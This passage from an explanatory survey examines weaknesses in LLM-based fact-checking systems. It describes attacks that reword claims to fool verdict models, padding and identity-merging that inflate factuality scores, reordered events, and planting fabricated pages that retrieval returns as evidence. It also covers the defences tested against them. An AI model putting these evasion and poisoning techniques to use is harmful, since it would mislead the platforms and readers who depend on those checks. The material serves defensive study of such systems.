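Leite and colleagues used a looser standard, requiring only that a rewrite remain true or false like the original, even if its meaning changed. In a sample of rewrites from the 15 techniques, about 90% met this standard, and most of the rest had become impossible to verify. That is good enough for averages, but it weakens their most dramatic result. In that test, an attacker who picked the most damaging of the 15 rewrites for each claim got 76% of the false FEVER claims accepted. If each rewrite independently had a 10% chance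 of failing the standard, about 79% of claims would have at least one bad rewrite among their 15, and the attacker could easily pick it as the most damaging.

Some of these altered claims arguably should count anyway. Someone who reads that "there is a narrative suggesting" a cover-up may believe there was one, and a "true" label would encourage that. For a platform that wants to protect its readers, the checker has failed. As with the unnamed heritage expert in the Tarnwick example, the practical answer is to check the claim inside the hedge and report the hedge separately. An experimenter can publish one figure for all changed verdicts and another for those where the rewording kept the original claim.

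### Simplifying the claim before searching

The reworded claims that misled the checker were harder to read, so Bethany and colleagues tried a defence in which GPT-4o put each incoming claim into plain language before the checker searched for evidence. They told it to keep the exact meaning and remove unnecessary complexity and ambiguous qualifiers.

This took only one extra model call per claim and reduced the attack's success rate by 40% to 65%. The rate fell from 30.35% to 10.57% for ICL, from 40.34% to 20.77% for Verifact, from 19.95% to 10.43% for Perplexity, and from 97.02% to 58.28% for ClaimBuster.

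The test conditions favoured the defence, though. Bethany and colleagues applied it only to finished attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence could run each attempt through a similar simplifier first and keep only the rewrites that still worked. The finished attacks had also been selected because they fooled the checker once. Search results and model answers vary between runs, so some attacks might have failed the second time without any defence. Resubmitting the attacks unchanged would have shown how many, but Bethany and colleagues don't report doing this. They also didn't test the defence on ordinary claims, where it could introduce new errors.

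The most likely new error is a lost qualifier. For example, an article might say that Tarnwick council "almost" painted its lighthouse green in 2019, because green lost a close vote. If a simplifier drops "almost", it creates the familiar false claim, and the checker rejects an accurate article. However, dropping "reportedly" from "the council reportedly painted its lighthouse green" is useful because it exposes the claim that needs checking. A simplifier therefore has to remove qualifiers that obscure the claim while keeping those that change what it says happened.

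Simplifying text for human readers can introduce errors. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) lists examples such as keeping only one of two independent arguments, or narrowing "wildlife" to "polar bears". According to *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025), automatic simplification often loses information or accuracy, and a system can reduce the harm by keeping the original unless the simplification meets certain criteria.

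Requiring the two versions to entail each other would also block the useful removal of "reportedly". It is safer to search with both versions and show both to the model that gives the verdict, though this doubles the number of searches.

Simplifying a claim can remove surplus words, but it also can't restore missing information, such as the fact that "the species" is the Malaysian plover. Claims that leave something out need a system like SUCEA, in which the model uses the results of a first search to fill the gaps. Liu and colleagues point out that without those results, it is unclear where the search is going wrong.

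### Other defences

Ou and colleagues suggest two more defences but test neither. The first is to train the verdict model on pairs of original and reworded claims so it learns to recognise common ways of rewording claims to mislead it. The second is to check the intermediate steps for search queries that no longer match the claim and for unreliable sources, and to correct these problems before the verdict.

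Training has had some success in the related task of matching claims to existing fact-checks. *When Claims Evolve* reports that changing how embedding models were trained and used improved their performance on edited claims by up to 17 percentage points, and by 10 points on unfamiliar kinds of data. A strong reranker recovered only part of the performance lost when claims were edited. Leite and colleagues, who didn't test any defences, warn that training a checker on persuasive rewrites may not make it robust against them.

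## Summarising the text and the evidence without changing the claim

In those experiments, an attacker reworded the claim. A fact-checker can cause similar errors itself when it uses a language model to summarise what it reads. Many systems summarise at two points, and an error at either can lead to a wrong verdict.

A summary of the submitted text can lose the claim before the search begins, as in the Tarnwick example. Summarising the evidence makes several long pages fit into the verdict step, but it can lose the detail that refutes the claim. Suppose the search finds the council notice, but the summary reads only "the council repainted the lighthouse in spring 2019". The summary leaves out the colour, so nothing in it contradicts the claim.

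A careful model would answer Not Enough Info when the evidence does not address the claim, but some models guess. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test on 300 claims in which two models received only evidence written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 21. Of these verdicts, 63% of the smaller model's and 81% of the larger model's were right, so the models may have remembered some answers from training.

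### How a summary changes a claim

| Error | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the claim | Visitors to the tower, still bright in the green the council chose in 2019, can see the islands. | Visitors to the tower can see the islands. |
| Drops a qualifier | The council may paint the lighthouse green. | The council will paint the lighthouse green. |
| Turns "X says that P" into "P" | A café owner says the council painted the lighthouse green. | The council painted the lighthouse green. |
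| Merges two events | In 2019 the council repainted the lighthouse and brought in green bins. | In 2019 the council turned its lighthouse and bins green. |
| Turns a refutation into a controversy | Council records show that the lighthouse was never green. | People disagree about whether the lighthouse was ever green. |

The same error can matter more in one summary than in the other. Dropping "a café owner says" from the summary of the submitted article is often useful, as with the heritage expert's remark, but dropping it from the evidence summary turns the café owner's mistake into support for the falsehood. If the article summary merges two events, the checker raises a false alarm about a claim the writer never made, while the same error in the evidence summary can make a false claim look true.

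Journalists call the last error in the table false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *MODS* (2025) describes a system that deliberately summarises both sides of yes-or-no questions, but only questions with equally valid sides, because a balanced answer to "Is the earth flat?" could spread misinformation. A fact-checker can't apply that restriction because it has to summarise the evidence before determining whether that evidence settles the question.

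A summary can also hide a disagreement between sources. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example about a drug recall. One document reports that the company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, and another reports that government investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. A language model's summary links the impurity to the supplier without mentioning the plant or making clear that the supplier story came from the company.

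Most research on summary errors uses documents that were not written to mislead a summariser. One exception is *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), whose tests include sources written to deceive. The experiments below on position, overgeneralisation, certainty, crowd workers and reused articles involve no attacker. An attacker might exploit the same weaknesses, but their error rates don't measure how often that would work.

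### Claims in the middle of a long text

In 2024, language models tended to summarise the middle of a long input less faithfully than its beginning and end. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on six collections of documents. They used MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a source, to score how well the documents supported each summary. In four of the collections, scores were generally lower for documents in the middle of the input.

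The dip did not appear in every collection. When the researchers moved the most important documents around, GPT-4o's score on one collection was 62.1% with those documents in the middle and about 68% with them at either end. On news stories the difference was less than two points, and on two collections of research articles the middle was the best place, by less than a point.

These scores measure only whether what a summary says is right, so a summary that omits the paint can still get full marks. Wan and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate faithfulness from coverage.

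The position of the answer in the input affects newer models much less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5 in earlier research. DeepSeek-V4 still had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic. Results varied less with position for models that reasoned at length before answering.

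*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models summarised several news articles together, changing the order of the articles made almost no difference to the score. However, that score counts words shared with a reference summary, so, like METEOR, it can miss a changed detail.

A question also tells the model what to look for, while a request for a general summary does not. The main reason to expect a summary to omit the green paint is now that it is a minor detail in an article about a harbour, rather than its position in the text. A good general summary would leave it out, so a better model won't necessarily fix the problem.

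### Broader and more certain than the source

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category instead of a specific or quantified group, put a past finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. For each wording of the request, it shows how many more summaries than abstracts had a broad conclusion.

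| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical review service. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

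Many of these changes would not affect a verdict. If an abstract says that surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers and the summary says "is associated", a checker would probably treat them alike. Other changes matter a good deal. One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "effective and safe". A checker that relied on this summary could find support for a safety claim that the conclusion did not make.

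One possible cause is that models give too much weight to unqualified statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated broad scientific claims higher than laypeople and experts did.

Models from 2026 still often drop qualifiers. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as news, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 46% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 56% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 70% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. GPT-5.4 more often lowered it, while the other two more often raised it.

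News style tends to produce confident wording, so these figures are probably too high for a fact-checker's summaries. In another test, five smaller or older models summarised, paraphrased or simplified whole abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, and they raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. People agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, so all these percentages are rough.

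Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the originals after one round and 40% after five. A checker that summarises each page and then summarises the summaries carries a similar risk.

Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is not a dependable solution. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 led to more changes in certainty than a temperature of 1. In the second experiment, however, telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, reduced the changes in news rewrites from 64% to 42%.

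### What newer models still leave out

Outright distortions have become rarer. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Neither invented or distorted anything in the 75 answers that the researchers assessed for each, while smaller models made a few such errors. But the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. Padding encourages omission, so reducing distortion alone would not protect the Tarnwick claim.

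People wrote more faithful summaries than the leading models of early 2026. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Human evaluators ranked the human version above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated it between 0.17 and 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, but found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. A summary that reads smoothly is therefore not necessarily accurate. The newer models available in December 2026 may have narrowed the gap.

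### People who judge claims from summaries

Summaries can also save time for people who check claims. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) recruited two groups of 100 online workers to judge 120 PolitiFact claims. One group could open full web pages, and the other could open summaries written by Llama 3 8B, which was given the claim. Five workers in each group rated each claim on PolitiFact's six-level scale.

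Both groups matched PolitiFact's rating about 31% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A majority vote among the five workers was right for 42% of claims with full pages and 38% with summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. Workers with summaries completed about 15% more judgements in the same time. The paper's conclusion puts the gain at nearly double, but the measured times don't support that.

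This is weak evidence that the summaries preserved what mattered. In both groups, about 85% of workers opened only one source per claim, so those with full pages may not have read much of them. Both groups also rated about three quarters of the most blatant falsehoods too generously. With accuracy this low, the test could easily fail to detect that summaries had dropped a decisive detail. Workers who read summaries agreed with each other more, but they could have been making the same mistakes.

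### False claims that survive as controversies

A summary can do further harm if it later becomes a source. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu had four models from 2026 write short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. The models worked from outside reports, three quarters of which gave a false version of the fact. From the third round, one set of writers also received the previous round's articles, while another received more outside reports.

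| Final articles, out of 96 | Outside reports only | Earlier articles reused |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Reject it | 15 | 18 |

With reuse, fewer articles endorsed the false claim, but more articles contained it. Subtracting those that endorsed or rejected the claim leaves about 60 articles that mentioned it without saying whether it was true, up from about 48. For example, one false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston. An article reported that "most community posts" placed it there, which described the posts accurately but didn't tell readers where the briefing was held.

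Reuse had a small, uneven effect. One model, Kimi K2.6, produced six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. The false version was also common without reuse, because most of the outside reports contained it. For the same reason, removing the false detail from the reused articles made little difference. A fact-checker that stores its own summaries and searches them later could create a similar loop, so it should store the original pages too.

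### Summaries written for one claim

It is safest to extract the submitted text's statements before summarising anything, even though this requires more searches. Once the checker has a claim, it can request summaries of the evidence that address that claim. These are more likely to keep the details that matter, such as the colour when the claim is about green paint. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) describes an early version of this approach, in which a model summarised each page separately with respect to the claim and marked irrelevant pages.

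General summaries are poorly suited to fact-checking. *SumRank* (2026) notes that models trained to write smooth overviews delete the exact details needed to rank documents by relevance. The summary prompt should also ask for conditions and disagreements. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether condensed text preserves evidence, instructs the model to keep conflicting evidence and any condition on which the answer depends.

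With this defence, an article with 12 statements and ten pages of evidence for each would need 120 summaries. Merging the summaries would reduce the computation needed for the verdict, but Wan and colleagues found that merging separate summaries made them less faithful in every collection they tested. The method can't recover a detail that the model fails to recognise as relevant, and a model that knows the claim may read it into a vague page.

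### Quotations beside the summary

A checker can attach to each sentence of a summary the exact words that support it. *Attributable by Construction* links each statement to specific passages in the source documents. A simple program can then catch invented quotations by confirming that the quoted words appear on the page, which takes very little computation. The main drawbacks are a longer input for the verdict step and less freedom in writing. According to *GenerationPrograms* (2025), to trace every sentence precisely, the system must either track each edit or build the summary entirely from copied text.

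An exact quotation can still mislead. It might stop just before "red and white", or repeat the café owner's mistake. It can also be unclear on its own. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which identifies neither the man nor the company. Keeping the neighbouring sentences would solve some of these problems but add more text.

### Checking the summary against its source

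An entailment check tests whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. It can catch dropped qualifiers and merged events, but needs at least one more model call per summary. Wan and colleagues found these checks unreliable on long sources. Across eight collections with human judgements, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 64.1% and MiniCheck 63.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the summary with each document separately was almost as accurate with GPT-4o, and it removed the effect of document order.

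Current models are probably better at this than GPT-4o, but Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues warn that altered quantities, reversed causes and reordered events remain hard to detect. An entailment check also misses omissions in a summary, as it does in extracted claims.

The check also needs to cover the whole source. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that gives its models only the first 2,000 characters of the source article, along with results from Wikipedia and the web. A 500-word article has about 3,000 characters, so the system would leave out the last third. It might then reject an accurate summary sentence for lack of evidence.

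### Original passages for the verdict

Giving the verdict step the original passages avoids errors in the evidence summary, but it also means more text to read, including any padding. In *ContextClaim* (2026), adding raw search results sometimes helped and sometimes hurt Llama 3 and Mistral models, while summaries made performance steadier. The task was to decide whether a statement was checkable, not whether it was true. Stronger models may also cope better with raw text.

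A model can also misjudge good evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues found 56 wrong verdicts in cases where the system had the complete evidence. In 33 of them, the system answered Not Enough Info although the evidence settled the claim. In eight of those, a review step meant to catch problems with attribution had withheld the verdict.

A sensible compromise is to use claim-focused summaries to choose the passages, then have the model reach its verdict from the original passages, with a sentence or two on either side. With three 100-word passages for each of 12 statements, the model would read 3,600 words. This method would still miss a passage whose summary left out the important detail, so the checker should occasionally compare its verdicts with those it reaches from the full pages.

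## Reaching one verdict on a text with many statements

At this stage the checker has a verdict on each statement in the text. Many users want one verdict on the whole text, so the system needs a rule for combining the separate verdicts. A bad rule can hide a falsehood even when every earlier step worked correctly.

### The share of supported statements

One option is to report what share of the statements the evidence supports. The best-known score of this kind comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. For a text *y*, a list of its statements *A* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

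$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

Each statement counts as 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, and |*A*| is the number of statements.

Min and colleagues designed the score to compare language models, using biographies the models had written. An all-or-nothing rule would give 0 to both a biography with 67% of its statements supported and one with 10%, although the first is clearly better. Their score gives every statement equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing models but not for judging an article written to mislead.

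An article with 19 true statements and one false one scores 95%, even if the false one is its central claim. The writer can raise the score further by adding true statements. With one false statement, a text needs nine true ones to reach 90% and 99 to reach 99%. The Tarnwick article, with 11 true statements and the false claim about green paint, scores 92%.

The score also doesn't distinguish a statement that the source refutes from one that it never mentions. An article could score 95% because it contains a serious falsehood or because the source doesn't mention one harmless detail.

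### Obvious and repeated statements

Padding can raise the score even when it adds no information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is a human. They trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts, then scored them with FActScore and with their correction, Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
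|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and knows very little, yet its obvious facts scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies.

Core selects which statements to count. It first gives each statement *c* a weight based on how surprising it is:

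$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

*H* is a list of things that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A model estimates the probability *P* of each statement given *H*. A statement with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with 0.05 gets a weight of 3. Core then picks the set of statements with the highest total weight in which no statement implies another. It leaves out "He was a pilot" if the set includes "He was the command module pilot of Apollo 11".

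In another experiment, closer to the problem of expanded texts, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported statements false, and added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

However, Core would keep most of the padding in the Tarnwick article, because the opening hours, the harbour walk and the history of the lighthouse are distinct and informative. The article would still score around 90%. Core can also lower the scores of ordinary text. On medical answers checked by web search, it reduced Mistral's normal score from 83.4% to 71.3%.

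Some models that score a whole text at once are even easier to mislead. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested models that judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. In one hand-picked example, adding the meaningless phrase "the document discusses" to a false statement about water raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49. Such phrases also raised the average scores of several specialised models by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did.

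GPT-4o-mini was hardly affected when simply asked to rate consistency. It had a different weakness, relying on its own knowledge when the source disagreed. It preferred the unsupported summary to the supported one in 3.1% of cases where the source contradicted well-known facts, compared with 0.2% of cases where the source didn't.

### When one refuted statement is enough

A stricter rule is to label the whole text false if the evidence refutes any statement in it. Under this rule, padding can't outweigh the false claim, but each added statement is another one the checker could wrongly mark as refuted.

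Suppose the checker wrongly refutes 3% of true statements and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags an entirely true text of 20 statements is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

| Statements in a true text | Flagged, if 3% of true statements fail | Flagged, if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 5% |
| 12 | 31% | 11% |
| 20 | 46% | 18% |
| 50 | 78% | 39% |

To flag only 5% of true 20-statement texts, the checker could wrongly refute no more than about one true statement in 390. This figure assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster, as when one bad source affects several statements in the same text. The checker then flags fewer true texts than the table shows.

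Requiring two refuted statements before flagging a text would reduce the 46% to 12%. But the checker would then miss a text with a single false claim unless it also wrongly refuted a true statement. Even if it always recognised the false claim, it would flag only 44% of such texts.

The strict rule works better within a sentence, where there are fewer parts to get wrong. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits only complex sentences. The system rejects a sentence if the evidence refutes any part and accepts it if the evidence supports every part. It rewrites unresolved parts as fuller claims and searches again, but it doesn't recheck refuted parts, so one mistaken refutation is enough to reject a true sentence.

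A checker could instead re-examine every refuted statement before flagging a text. If the second check also wrongly refuted 3% of true statements, independently of the first, the chance of flagging a true 20-statement text would fall from 46% to about 2%. However, it is hard to find a second check that makes different mistakes from the first.

### More readings, more roles or a larger model

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares several ways of using more computation to reach a verdict. Its main test used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professionals had fact-checked. Each method received the same evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims, and none could search for more.

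The most elaborate method, called a Tribunal, divides the work among several roles. Two propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor then judges each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or gives no verdict.

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Wrong definite verdicts | Tokens per claim |
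|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model, one reading | 186 | 203 | 50 | 3,754 |
| 27-billion-parameter model, one reading | 156 | 146 | 28 | 3,824 |
| 9-billion-parameter model, vote of five readings | 196 | 212 | 49 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, 9-billion-parameter model in every role | 164 | 166 | 36 | 17,244 |

A definite verdict is anything except Not Enough Info. The larger model did worse overall because it often answered Not Enough Info. One claim named two men who had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the jail sentence but didn't name the men, so the larger model answered Not Enough Info. The smaller model accepted the claim, which the fact-checkers had rated as supported.

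For a text with many statements, this caution may be an advantage. Under the strict rule, a single wrongly refuted statement is enough for a true article to be judged false, but an undecided one has no such effect. The larger model gave 28 wrong definite verdicts and the smaller one gave 50. Not all of these would cause false alarms, because some were false claims accepted as true. The vote of five had the most correct verdicts but barely reduced the number of wrong definite ones. For an article of 20 statements, it would also use about 370,000 tokens, compared with 75,000 for single readings.

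The Tribunal did better as a second opinion. In this setup, the smaller model's verdict stood unless the Tribunal reached one of its own. Together they got 195 claims right, almost the same as the vote and at a similar cost, though the Tribunal also overturned seven correct verdicts. Its results depended mostly on the auditor, and changing the models that proposed the quotations made little difference.

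A model from another developer was not necessarily a more independent check. The researchers measured how much two models' errors overlapped on the same claims, where 0 is the overlap expected from their accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap. The score was 0.78 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size, but 0.52 for the two Qwen models of different sizes. A designer should therefore measure shared errors before relying on a second model.

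These models were fairly small and compressed, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the instructions using the 9-billion-parameter model. The strongest models of December 2026 might rank differently. The larger models' worse results may be due more to this setup than to their size.

### Weighting statements by importance

Another way to limit false alarms is to apply the strict rule only to important statements. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether existing scores reflect errors in the most important part of an answer. They collected long answers to 6,733 questions and had a model falsify the key fact in each. For example, an answer about the number of planets might say nine instead of eight and get everything else right. FActScore fell by only about 5% to 7%.

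Their alternative has GPT-4o label each statement as vital, okay or less important for answering the user's question. One version of the score flags the answer if any vital statement lacks support. Answers to questions with a single correct answer averaged 22 statements, about four of them vital. At a 3% error rate, checking only the vital statements would reduce the chance of flagging a true answer from 49% to 11%. Answers to open-ended questions averaged 29 statements, about 11 of them vital, so the chance of a false flag would fall less, from 59% to 28%.

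This works when a question defines what matters. An article submitted for checking usually comes without one, so someone has to decide what is important. *Beyond Precision* (2026) has a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for centrality to the topic, then combines the two ratings. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses several reference models and gives a fact more weight if more of them mention it. Its weighted scores had a 0.70 correlation with human judgements.

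All these methods would probably give the green paint claim a low weight, because it is an aside that reference models are unlikely to mention. Weighting therefore helps with a false central claim surrounded by true details, but can make a hidden falsehood even easier to miss.

Importance could instead depend on what would happen if readers believed the statement. A false dose in a long article about a medicine matters however briefly the article mentions it. The people who run the checker have to judge this themselves rather than infer it from the structure of the text. Importance is also safer as a way to choose which refuted statements to recheck or show first than as a reason to ignore one. The checker can show readers the refuted sentence and its evidence alongside any overall label, so that a score of 95% doesn't hide an important error.

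### Two people with the same name

A text can be false as a whole even if every statement in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each statement, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, although it describes a man who never existed.

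Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models the five passages that a search returned for each name and asked for a biography. Several models often merged different people into one, although nobody had told them to mislead.

Their remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page only. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

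| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

D-FActScore reversed the order of the last two models. Llama copied more accurately from the passages but mixed up people more often. An automatic version ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but scored them up to eight points too high.

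All three models are old, and newer ones probably make this mistake less often. But the weakness in the scoring doesn't depend on which model wrote the text, and a person could merge two identities on purpose. The remedy is harder to apply on the open web, where a checker must first work out which pages are about which person.

### True events in a false order

Rearranging events can mislead in a similar way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which a man is violent towards his partner, she leaves him, and she later goes out with someone else. If a text presents the same events with the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts.

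Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, presenting each as following the last. The test had four levels of difficulty, ranging from the easiest, where 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, to the hardest, where only 5% to 15% were. People who examined 200 of the stories found that nearly all changed the meaning while leaving the individual events intact.

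The detectors compared each text with the original book chapter or transcript. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a correct summary above a rearranged one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | How it reads the text | Average score | Score on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Statement by statement | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore | Sentence by sentence | 56.6% | 56.3% |
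| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 58.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Whole text | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Statement by statement, plus order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, because splitting the text discards the order of events. The same model did noticeably better when it read the whole text. The models tested were small or older. The test also gave them the true story, so it doesn't show how well a checker would do if it first had to find the right sequence of events on the web.

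DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks each statement. It also compares the order of the events that pass with their order in the source:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1 - \alpha) \, S_D$$

*S_E* and *S_D* are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, *S_EO* is the share of event pairs in the right order, and *α* is the share of all statements that are events.

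This recovers some of the lost information, but averaging still causes the same problem. Suppose a text has eight events and four descriptions, all true, but the writer has swapped two neighbouring events to reverse cause and effect. Only one of the 28 pairs of events is wrong, so the text scores about 98%. DoveScore was also only one point better on average than asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest level.

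A checker could instead treat the order of events as a separate claim, such as "the outing happened before the violence", and search for evidence on it. Checking every pair of events in a long article would take too many searches, so the checker would have to choose pairs whose order suggests cause or blame.

### Sound conclusions that mislead

Some systems translate claims into formal logic and accept those that follow from verified facts. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that this check can't rule out misleading text, because people routinely infer more than a sentence strictly implies.

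Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. The statement that tariffs will rise by 10% for "either France or some other European countries" follows logically, since an "or" statement is true if one part is. But readers will think other countries might face the increase, and nothing supports that. Similarly, "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests the fight came first and led to the decision. If he had already decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true.

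One objection is that people who spread falsehoods prefer blunt assertions to carefully built sentences. Chan and colleagues reply that a language model tuned to get past a logic-based checker could learn to write such sentences in large numbers. They also doubt that showing users the logical steps would solve the problem, because many users wouldn't read them or notice what was wrong.

*SoK* accepts that the argument identifies a real limit of formal methods, and warns that splitting a claim into true parts may lose what the original implied. It adds that the argument is weaker for arithmetic. One system that checked financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

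Chan and colleagues propose a method they call claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a claim, and the checker tests each one. The larger the share of conclusions the checker can't verify, the lower the claim's score. For the Tarnwick article, this could also catch a sentence that implies the lighthouse is green without saying so.

They haven't tested the method, and the model may produce inferences that no reader would make. Every inference also needs checking. With three inferences for each of 12 statements, the checker would have to verify 48 things instead of 12. At a 3% error rate, the strict rule would flag 77% of wholly true articles, so it is better to treat a doubtful inference as a reason to look more closely at a sentence than as a reason to reject the text.

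## Generated articles that turn up as evidence

So far, the generated article has been the text submitted for checking, but once it is online, a search can also return it as evidence. Suppose the Tarnwick article is already online when a checker looks for evidence that the council painted its lighthouse green in 2019. The article contains that false claim, so the claim ends up being used as evidence for itself. If the writer has published ten rewrites under different names, the checker may count ten sources in agreement, although all ten go back to one invented sentence.

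A 500-word article about a harbour should be a poor match for a short query about paint, because of dilution. But many systems store web pages as short passages, so the passage with the false aside is compared with the query separately. In the two-number toy scheme, a passage that only repeats the claim has a similarity of 1 to the query, while the council notice has 0.8. Splitting up pages makes buried falsehoods easier to find, as well as buried corrections.

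### What planting evidence requires

Anyone can submit a text to a public checker. To plant evidence, an attacker also has to publish it before the check, somewhere the checker searches, and get it ranked among the top results. The attacker doesn't need access to the checker's models. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration that an attacker could insert material into Wikipedia snapshots and other widely used datasets for under $60.

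Obscure claims are the easiest targets. Only three pages are at all relevant to the Tarnwick claim, so one planted page would make up a quarter of the evidence.

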